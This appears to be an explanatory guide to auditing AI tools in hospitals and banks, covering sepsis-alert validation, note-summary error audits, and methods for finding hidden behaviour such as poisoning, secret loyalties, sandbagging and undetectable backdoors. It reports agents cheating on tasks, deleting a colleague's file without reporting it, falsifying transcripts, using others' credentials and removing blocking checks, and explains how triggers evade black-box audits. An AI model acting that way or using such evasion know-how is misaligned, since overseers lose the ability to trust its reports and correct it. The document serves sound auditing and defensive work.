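A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, 6% of them involving sepsis, sees 50 sepsis cases a month and needs almost eight months to collect enough. It can launch sooner if it accepts a wider margin of error. A margin of eight points requires 96 cases, or about two months of admissions.

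### Why the same alert is less precise where sepsis is rare

Suppose the alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of patients who develop sepsis, and a specificity of 85%, meaning that it stays silent for 85% of those who don't. The share of its alerts that are correct is

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who develop sepsis. The table shows two hospitals with 10,000 admissions each.

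| Prevalence | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 600 | 480 | 1,410 | 25% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 1,470 | 10% |

The alert has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, but nurses in the second would answer about nine false alarms for each real case, compared with three in the first. To match the first hospital's precision, the alert would need a specificity of about 95% in the second.

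A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence at which it was measured. The auditor can't simply put the hospital's own prevalence into the formula, because specificity also varies between hospitals. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, 4.1% of the patients analysed at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth in Ohio. From prevalence alone, the formula would predict higher precision at Michigan, but precision was 13% there and 20% at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients were more complex and harder to tell apart, so specificity was 83% there, compared with 96% at MetroHealth.

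### Comparing groups of patients

Tuttle and colleagues' results by age show why the auditor should not compare groups by AUC alone. The model's AUC for patients under 34, the youngest group, was 0.87, slightly above its overall AUC. But at the threshold of 25, the alert caught only 19 of their 54 sepsis cases, or 35%, compared with 67% for patients over 69, the oldest group. The model ranked young patients well but gave most of them low scores, so most of those with sepsis stayed below the threshold. In the oldest group, it raised false alarms for about a third of patients without sepsis.

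With only 54 cases, the true rate for young patients could be from about 24% to 49%. Even the upper figure is well below the rate for older patients, so the hospital has good reason to consider a lower threshold for younger patients. The lower threshold would cause more false alarms among them.

Neither Tuttle and colleagues nor Wong, Currey and colleagues found large differences in performance by sex or race beyond those explained by the groups' different sepsis rates. Performance can vary more between departments. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill and the scores separate patients less well. An auditor might reasonably approve the alert for one department and not for another.

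### Whether staff act on the alert

After launch, the auditor should check who saw each alert, how soon, and what they did next. Suppose the model flags 480 of the hospital's 600 sepsis cases. If staff respond to 60% of alerts, equally often whether the alert is correct or false, the alerts lead to action in only 288 of the 600 cases.

How staff respond to an alert can matter as much as the model that produces it. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in MetroHealth's emergency department, where alerts went to a pharmacist as well as the doctors. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. A model with poor accuracy elsewhere seems to have helped when someone was responsible for following up its alerts.

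Evidence that these alerts save lives is weaker. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. The study compared patients before and after the launch and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff started looking harder for sepsis after the launch, they would have found milder cases, and the death rate would have fallen even if the alert saved nobody. A hospital can get better evidence by switching the alert on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing them with wards that don't have it yet.

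### Auditing a tool that writes notes

Two correct summaries of the same record can use different words, so the auditor can't mark them against an answer key. The practical method is to have clinicians compare each summary with the source notes, looking for statements that the notes don't support and for omissions.

Omissions are harder to see because a fluent summary reads as if it were complete. Before reading the summary, the clinicians should therefore list the facts that the next doctor needs. The sample should include plenty of long records and records of patients who take many medicines, since these contain the most facts that the model could omit.

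The clinicians also need a severity scale with examples, such as this one.

| Grade | Effect if nobody corrects it | Invention | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | None on care | The patient came by taxi | The patient came by bus |
| Moderate | Delay or extra work | The patient has had this year's flu vaccine | A blood test is due in three months |
| Serious | Could harm the patient | The patient takes a blood thinner | The patient is allergic to penicillin |

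At least two clinicians should grade each error independently. Suppose they grade 200 errors. Both call 20 of them serious and 150 not serious, and they split over the other 30, with each calling 15 of those serious. They agree on 85%, but they would often agree by chance because most errors are not serious. Each of them calls 35 of the 200 serious, so chance alone would produce agreement on

0.175² + 0.825² = 71%

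Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is only moderate agreement (1 is perfect). The number of serious errors could be 20 or 50, depending on how the auditor treats the disagreements. The clinicians should therefore discuss them and define the grades more precisely before grading the rest.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported an audit of this kind in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians checked 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts, under various prompts and settings. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software that writes such notes.

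These percentages sound small because they are rates per sentence. There were 191 inventions, or about four for every ten notes, and 1,712 omissions, or nearly four in every note. The clinicians judged 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions. An audit that checked only for inventions would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

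Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, so the auditor should mix in some written by doctors and hide from reviewers who wrote which. Williams and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 hospital stays in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Reviewers rated the two kinds of summary about equally good overall, but found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's summaries and 1.82 in the doctors'. Both of these studies used versions of GPT-4, now several generations old. Their methods are still useful, but a hospital should not assume that its own tool has the same error rates.

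Vendors' figures need the same scrutiny. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose product summarised patients' records at several Texas hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Clinicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to support such a rate per summary with 95% confidence. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates figures like these, or to have an independent auditor assess them.

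### Hospitals that cannot afford an audit

Many hospitals do little of this. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. In the following year's survey, the US health department reported 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts, and a hospital could answer yes after a much less thorough test than the ones described here.

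In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on using AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool, how they evaluated bias and whether they can help validate it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. A summary in the medical journal JAMA, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), also lists testing on local data, regular bias audits and confidential reporting of safety incidents to independent bodies.

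Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary. CHAI says each organisation may interpret it flexibly. The Joint Commission has since added a certification, which is also voluntary, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. A hospital could therefore skip local testing without breaking any rule in the guidance.

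Small hospitals object that they lack the money and staff to test models locally. The survey supports this, as Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Small hospitals also have fewer cases to test on. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 2% sees 100 sepsis cases a year, so it would need almost four years to collect the 384 required for a margin of error of four points.

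*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposes having specialist laboratories test products for everyone. A laboratory could rule out bad products cheaply, but it could not tell a hospital which threshold to use, because the right threshold varied so much among just four health systems.

Hospitals could also test together. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each of their sites and combined only the results, so no patient data left any hospital. Together, ten small hospitals with 100 sepsis cases a year each could collect 384 cases in under five months and share the cost of one statistician. The hospitals should be similar, and each should still check its own results, because a good average can hide a site where the alert fails.

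Each hospital would then have much less to do. It could run the alert in shadow mode for two weeks to check that the data arrives and count the alerts. Neither task requires diagnosing sepsis. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year should expect about 31 alerts in that time. If it gets 60, it should postpone the launch until someone has found out why.

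## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

By the end of a shadow-mode trial, the hospital knows which patients had sepsis and can count the cases the alert missed. But the trial would not reveal a behaviour whose trigger never occurred, so an auditor has to search for it, often without knowing what it is.

Suppose the bank wants an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay any invoice under $10,000 by itself. The auditor runs the agent on 3,000 past invoices and finds no serious mistake, so its error rate on invoices like these is probably below 0.1%. But the agent also pays any invoice that carries a certain reference number, whether or not the bank ordered anything. No past invoice carries that number, so the test could not reveal this hidden behaviour. Someone who knows the number can put it on every invoice they send, so the auditor can't use the 0.1% figure to estimate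 how much the bank could lose.

In a treatment system, a hidden behaviour may be harder to notice afterwards. A model that drafts prescriptions might favour one manufacturer's drug whenever two drugs were suitable. Each prescription would look reasonable to the doctor who signs it, and the pattern would be visible only across thousands of patients.

### Where hidden behaviour comes from

Outsiders can plant a behaviour by getting examples of it into the training data, which researchers call poisoning. Developers collect much of their text from the public web and can't vouch for all of it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a vendor trains the model further on its own data, that creates another opportunity for poisoning.

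A developer, a vendor or one of their employees could also deliberately train a model to favour a particular company or person. Lamerton and Roger call this a secret loyalty.

Developers create other hidden behaviours by accident. They often reward agents during training for passing an automatic check, and an agent can learn to pass the check without doing the task. A developer that tries to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, which makes the model seem weaker than it is (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

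How much an auditor can rely on the developer depends on the likely source of the hidden behaviour. A developer has strong reason to help find behaviour that arose by accident or that an outsider introduced by poisoning the training data. If the developer planted the behaviour itself, the auditor can put little trust in its documents and answers.

### Cheating, which an auditor can measure

Auditors should begin with undesired behaviour they can name in advance, such as cheating, because they can test for it and calculate a rate. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that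 another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
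| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ so much among Google DeepMind's three models that the bank needs the rate for the exact model behind its payment agent. If the agent had 50 similar chances to cheat on each of 250 working days, it would cheat 100 times a year even at a rate of 0.8%, and 1,000 times at 8%.

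Each rate applies only to the test that produced it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate CheatBench had recorded by October, but it is more than twice Gray Swan's figure for the same model. Graders also miss some cheating. NIST searched old test records for cheating and cautions that its figures reflect what its detection tool found, not how the models behaved in every case.

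The auditor can measure cheating in the bank's own setting, for example by giving the agent a queue of invoices to clear by five o'clock, some with no matching order, and counting how often it invents a match. This test covers only a form of cheating the auditor has already thought of, so finding behaviour that nobody has thought of requires a broader search.

### Five ways to search

**Questioning.** The auditor asks the model whether it favours anyone or follows instructions it has not disclosed. The auditor can also write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Questioning takes little effort, but it fails if the model was trained to deny the behaviour. An agent's written reasoning can reveal more than its answers, though the record may not be trustworthy. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR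 found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

**Automated multi-turn probing.** A second AI model plays the part of users and colleagues, invents situations and continues each conversation for many turns. Petri, an open-source tool, does this from short instructions about what to try. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI uses similar agents on its own models. These agents found models using someone else's credentials to finish a task, deleting a check that blocked them and inventing data without telling the user, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. Probing can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

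**Completing text outside the chat format.** Chat software adds markers that show who is speaking. An auditor can leave them out and give the model plain text to continue, such as the opening of a report about the model's behaviour. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message. Training a model to deny something usually targets its answers as an assistant, so the denial may not carry over to these other kinds of writing.

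Auditors can read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The auditor records the activations for many honest and many deceptive statements, finds the direction in which the two sets differ, and measures how far a new activation lies in that direction. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one topic or idea. Newer tools translate activations into sentences.

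**Inspecting training data.** The auditor searches the data for suspicious examples by keyword, or has another model rate how concerning each example is. This is the only one of the five methods that can find a planted behaviour without the model having to show any sign of it.

| Method | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Chat | Anyone who can reach the endpoint |
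| Automated probing | Chat, ideally with control of the system prompt | The same, if the endpoint accepts a system prompt |
| Text completion | An interface that accepts text without the chat format | Anyone, for open-weight models; mainly the developer, for closed ones |
| Internal activity | The weights, or a tool that the developer runs | Anyone with the hardware, for open-weight models; the developer and its assessors, for closed ones |
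| Training data | The data itself | The developer, and the vendor for any training it did |

The assessors working inside OpenAI may also receive training data, as thezvi reports. A hospital's auditor is unlikely to get a closed model's training data or weights.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. The organisers can check the answer because they know what was planted. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They had trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of the automated graders used in training, even when this made its answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it.

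Four teams investigated without knowing what the model had learned. Three had the weights and the training data, and all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send messages to the model and did not find it. Direct questioning never revealed the objective, according to Lamerton and Roger's summary.

This result, often cited as evidence for giving auditors more access, rests on a comparison with only one team that lacked that access, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other three teams had both weights and data, so the game can't show which of the two mattered more. The teams also never audited a model without hidden behaviour, so their false-positive rate is unknown.

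### AuditBench

A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), tested search tools on 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four models, varying the training method and how strongly they trained the model not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

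At the end of a run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

| Tools the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations that Petri had already run | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
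| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The 58% success rate overstates how useful the agent would be in a real audit. An auditor of a real product would have to investigate all ten of the agent's guesses, without knowing which, if any, were right. The agent also started from the premise that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many models without one it would have wrongly flagged.

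An auditor will usually gain more by changing search methods than by repeating one, because how easily a behaviour is found depends on the method. Three chat-only runs would find a behaviour 73% of the time if each had an independent 35.5% chance, but the actual chance varies widely between behaviours. The chat-only agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Adding Petri's conversations raised the result for agreeing with mistaken users to 41 runs. It lowered the result for animal welfare to 37, because agents that read the conversations spent less time exploring for themselves.

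How the researchers trained a behaviour into a model mattered more than the choice of tool. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against admitting it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor usually doesn't know which kind of model a commercial product more closely resembles.

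Tools that read internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training. Sometimes the tools revealed useful information that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only for the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

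The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of the same tools, so the figures may understate what an auditor could do today.

### Models that underperform on purpose

An AI system may have an ability and not show it during an audit, which researchers call sandbagging. The bank's payment agent may fail every attempt to get around its spending limit and still be able to do it. Auditors often treat a low score like this as reassuring, and may conclude that the agent lacks the ability.

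Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect models that perform below their real ability. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

In the first round, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three innocent ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The probes did point to a sandbagging model, but the innocent models' odd habits also set them off, so the auditors didn't know when to trust the probes.

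In the second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. This brought their score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher test score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The bank may not need that proof. If it wants to know what the agent could do at worst, the auditor can train a copy on one correct example of the task, test the copy and use the higher of the two scores. The example has to come from the same task, because training on other tasks did not work. The auditor also needs permission to train the model, which the vendor of a closed product may be unable to give.

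### A loyalty to one person

Lamerton and Roger studied a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. They trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The main versions did so in about 70% of conversations with such users and in at most one in 40 with other users.

The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, including questioning and text completion, varying how much the auditor knew beforehand. None worked when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Knowing to look for a secret loyalty didn't help, nor did knowing which kind of user would trigger it. Across seven models, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty, and neither did Petri's automated conversations.

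The auditor could detect the loyalty only after learning whom the model favoured, and even then rarely. Direct questions revealed it in 7% to 17% of responses from the four main models, and in at most 3% of responses from three models trained on more diluted poisoned data.

An auditor can look for a hidden loyalty by listing who might benefit from one and testing each name. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor both the trigger and a name, one model showed the behaviour in 18% of responses for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. The auditor has to compare names because untrained models also produced some responses that looked loyal. But testing 20 possible beneficiaries with ten possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 4,000 conversations, and the auditor would still miss the loyalty if the right name wasn't on the list.

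Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations at random from each training set and had a model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among 100 | Given the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

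Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But the monitor raised two false alarms in each sample, or roughly 2% of the innocent conversations, and gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned ones. If those rates held in a set of 100,000 conversations with 100 poisoned ones, the monitor would flag about 40 of the poisoned conversations along with some 2,200 innocent ones. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person about 75 hours, which is feasible in an audit of a payment system. The same method would be impractical for the billions of documents used to train a large language model.

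The poisoned conversations in this study encouraged violence, so they stood out. Examples that teach a model to favour one supplier's invoices could look like ordinary office work. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might craft data to evade a monitor.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

Sometimes an auditor suspects a specific behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present a method for this case in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The auditor trains a copy of the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but allows only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less change than a model that doesn't.

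The measure is a ratio:

recovered share = score after limited training / score after full training

Kane and colleagues applied it to a version of Qwen that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

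The researchers also made five pairs of models, each with one model that had a hidden behaviour and one that did not. Ten methods of eliciting the behaviour, with 100 responses each, could not distinguish the models within the pairs. Limited training distinguished them in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. The researchers had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly, so results might be weaker in harder cases.

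A hospital's auditor could use this method to check whether a model tends to claim that it has read the allergy record when it hasn't. The auditor would need permission to train the model and a result to compare with, such as one from a similar model or an unrelated behaviour. The auditor would also have to try training different numbers of parameters, because training too many removes the difference between the results and training too few teaches the model nothing. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

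### How far to trust tools that read internal activity

Researchers who study the internal workings of models hoped for years to explain them completely. Early methods looked promising on tiny models but disappointed on real ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

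Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more practical aims in 2025, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex settings and long chains of reasoning. A bank's payment agent involves all three.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions examined in one Qwen model had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but objects to comparing the 90% with a much lower earlier figure, because the two figures measure different things. Even if the estimate is right, an auditor who knows what each neuron responds to still has to work out whether the neurons together make the agent favour a supplier.

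Translating activations into sentences may be more useful for audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. Agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

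The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, so a plausible sentence may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods, and an auditor should do the same. For example, if the description of an invoice mentions special treatment for a supplier, the auditor can change the supplier's name and see whether the agent's decision changes.

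*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to safety work that could help within 18 months. It reports that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations to support its production monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The researchers who built the tools have the best access to the models, so an outside auditor should not claim that the tools are more reliable than those researchers do.

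### Planted and natural behaviours

In most of these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviours, so they could check the results against a known answer. It is unclear whether behaviours that arise naturally are easier or harder to find.

Some evidence suggests that deliberately planted behaviours are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a short burst of training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while one that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues add that a password-locked model may recover its abilities more readily than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

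On the other hand, researchers who plant a behaviour can also train the model not to reveal it, which wouldn't happen with a behaviour that arose by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models never had to reason in writing about when to underperform. A model that works this out for itself might leave a written record of its reasoning.

Kane and colleagues' method detected two natural behaviours, Qwen's false claims about code and another model's tendency to express distress in long conversations, but other researchers had already found both. Tests like these can only use known behaviours, so they don't show how often a method would find an unknown one. An auditor should therefore not quote AuditBench's 58% as the chance of finding a hidden behaviour in the bank's agent.

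### What a buyer's auditor can do

An auditor who can only send letters through the referral tool can search for favouritism by changing names, as the bank's auditor did with loan files. Suppose the auditor makes 20 copies of each of 100 urgent letters, each copy with a different clinic's name. If the tool flags between 93 and 97 letters for each of 19 clinics but only 60 for the other, the clinic's name is affecting its decisions. This test takes 2,000 runs. It would miss a trigger that depended on the patient's address, so the auditor should also vary other details that ought not to matter.

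If the vendor built the tool on an open-weight model, the auditor can ask for the vendor's version of the weights and use every method except inspecting the original training data. The vendor can also show the auditor any data it used for further training, and a set of 50,000 letters, for example, is small enough to search completely.

Before hiring a specialist, a hospital can ask for a demonstration. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so someone else can mix ten of them with ten ordinary models without telling the specialist which are which. Suppose the specialist correctly flags six of the altered models but also flags four of the ordinary ones. If one product in 100 had a hidden behaviour, a specialist with the same error rates would flag about 40 of the other 99, and fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct. The hospital should then respond to a flag by running the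 tests on clinic names before considering whether to cancel the contract.

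## Why a clean search does not rule out hidden behaviour

Suppose a specialist searches the bank's payment agent and finds nothing. The agent may have no hidden behaviour, or it may have one that the search never set off. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out when an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell these two cases apart. The argument has three premises:

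- The behaviour appears only under a trigger.
- The trigger is rare in the test cases and common in use.
- On every other input, the model's answers are the same as a safe model's.

If all three are true, a test that misses the trigger gives the same result for the safe model and the unsafe one, however carefully the auditor reads the answers.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested in hardly any snow and then bought by someone who lives where it snows most of the year. It can also be deliberate. No past invoice carries the reference number that triggers the payment agent's hidden behaviour, but a fraudster who knows the number could soon be sending one in ten of the invoices the agent receives.

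### How many tests it takes to hit a trigger

Let ε (epsilon) be the share of test cases that contain the trigger. The chance that m random cases all miss it is (1 − ε)^m. If the auditor accepts a chance η (eta) of missing it, the number of cases needed is about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, the miss probability η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so this is the 3/n rule for error-free tests, solved for the number of tests n.

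| Share of test cases with the trigger | Cases for a 95% chance of a hit | Cases for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

An auditor who tests 10,000 invoices has only a 1% chance of including one that sets off a trigger found in one invoice in a million. Even if one does, someone has to notice that the payment was wrong.

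### How wrong the risk estimate can be

Srivastava also asks how accurately the auditor can estimate the risk in real use. For random test cases, no method can guarantee an expected error below

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Here δ (delta) is the share of cases in deployment that contain the trigger. L is how much worse the average outcome is with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected error is the average distance between the estimated and true risk, for whichever model, safe or unsafe, has the larger average.

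Suppose one live invoice in ten carries the reference number (δ = 0.1), the agent always wrongly pays those invoices and makes no other mistakes (L = 1), one test invoice in a million carries it (ε = 10^-6), and the auditor runs 10,000 tests:

(0.1 × 1 / 4) × (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 0.025 × 0.99 ≈ 0.025

The true risk is 0% if the agent is safe and 10% if it isn't, and any method of estimating it will be off by an average of at least 2.5 percentage points for one of the two agents. The actual minimum is about twice that. Since the two agents produce nearly identical test results, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 5%, which is five points off either way. An auditor who reports zero, as most would after a clean test, is right about the safe agent but ten points off about the other.

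More tests barely lower the bound until their number approaches 1/ε. The bound is still 0.023 with 100,000 tests, but it falls to 0.009 with a million and 0.001 with three million.

### Choosing each test in light of the last

When an answer looks odd, auditors usually try a similar input next, which Srivastava calls adaptive evaluation. This can't help when the earlier answers contain no clues. To show this, Srivastava uses a random-looking mathematical function to scatter the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour across all possible inputs. Each new input the auditor tries then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, so m tests find one with a probability of at most mε.

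But a trigger scattered this way comes up as rarely in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00000025 in the example, which is too small to worry a bank. The hidden risk can be large only if someone knows the trigger and uses it, and the auditor cannot work it out.

Srivastava constructs a model with hidden behaviour that an auditor has almost no chance of triggering. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Anyone with the secret can turn any live input into a trigger. An auditor who can compute the function could also make a trigger, by picking any second part and calculating the first part to match. The result therefore applies to black-box access,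 because an auditor with access to the model's weights might find the function there.

A fraudster can hide from black-box testing much more simply, by using a reference number with 20 random digits as the trigger. An auditor who tried a million numbers a second would need more than a million years, on average, to find it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted along with its trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company secretly sells applicants instructions for altering the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some backdoors of this kind, no test that runs in a practical amount of time can distinguish the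 altered model from an honestly trained one.

| Model | What the auditor can examine | Assumption behind the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Outputs | One-way functions exist |
| A network with one hidden layer, built on random Fourier features | Outputs, weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Outputs, weights and training data | Sparse PCA, a problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard |

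Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on the first for digital signatures and on lattice problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

The proof that covers any classifier uses digital signatures. The company makes the model check for a valid signature hidden in the application. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the company has the key to make one, so an auditor can't find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. Seeing other people's successful applications doesn't help. But the construction doesn't hide the check itself, so an auditor who can read the model may notice it.

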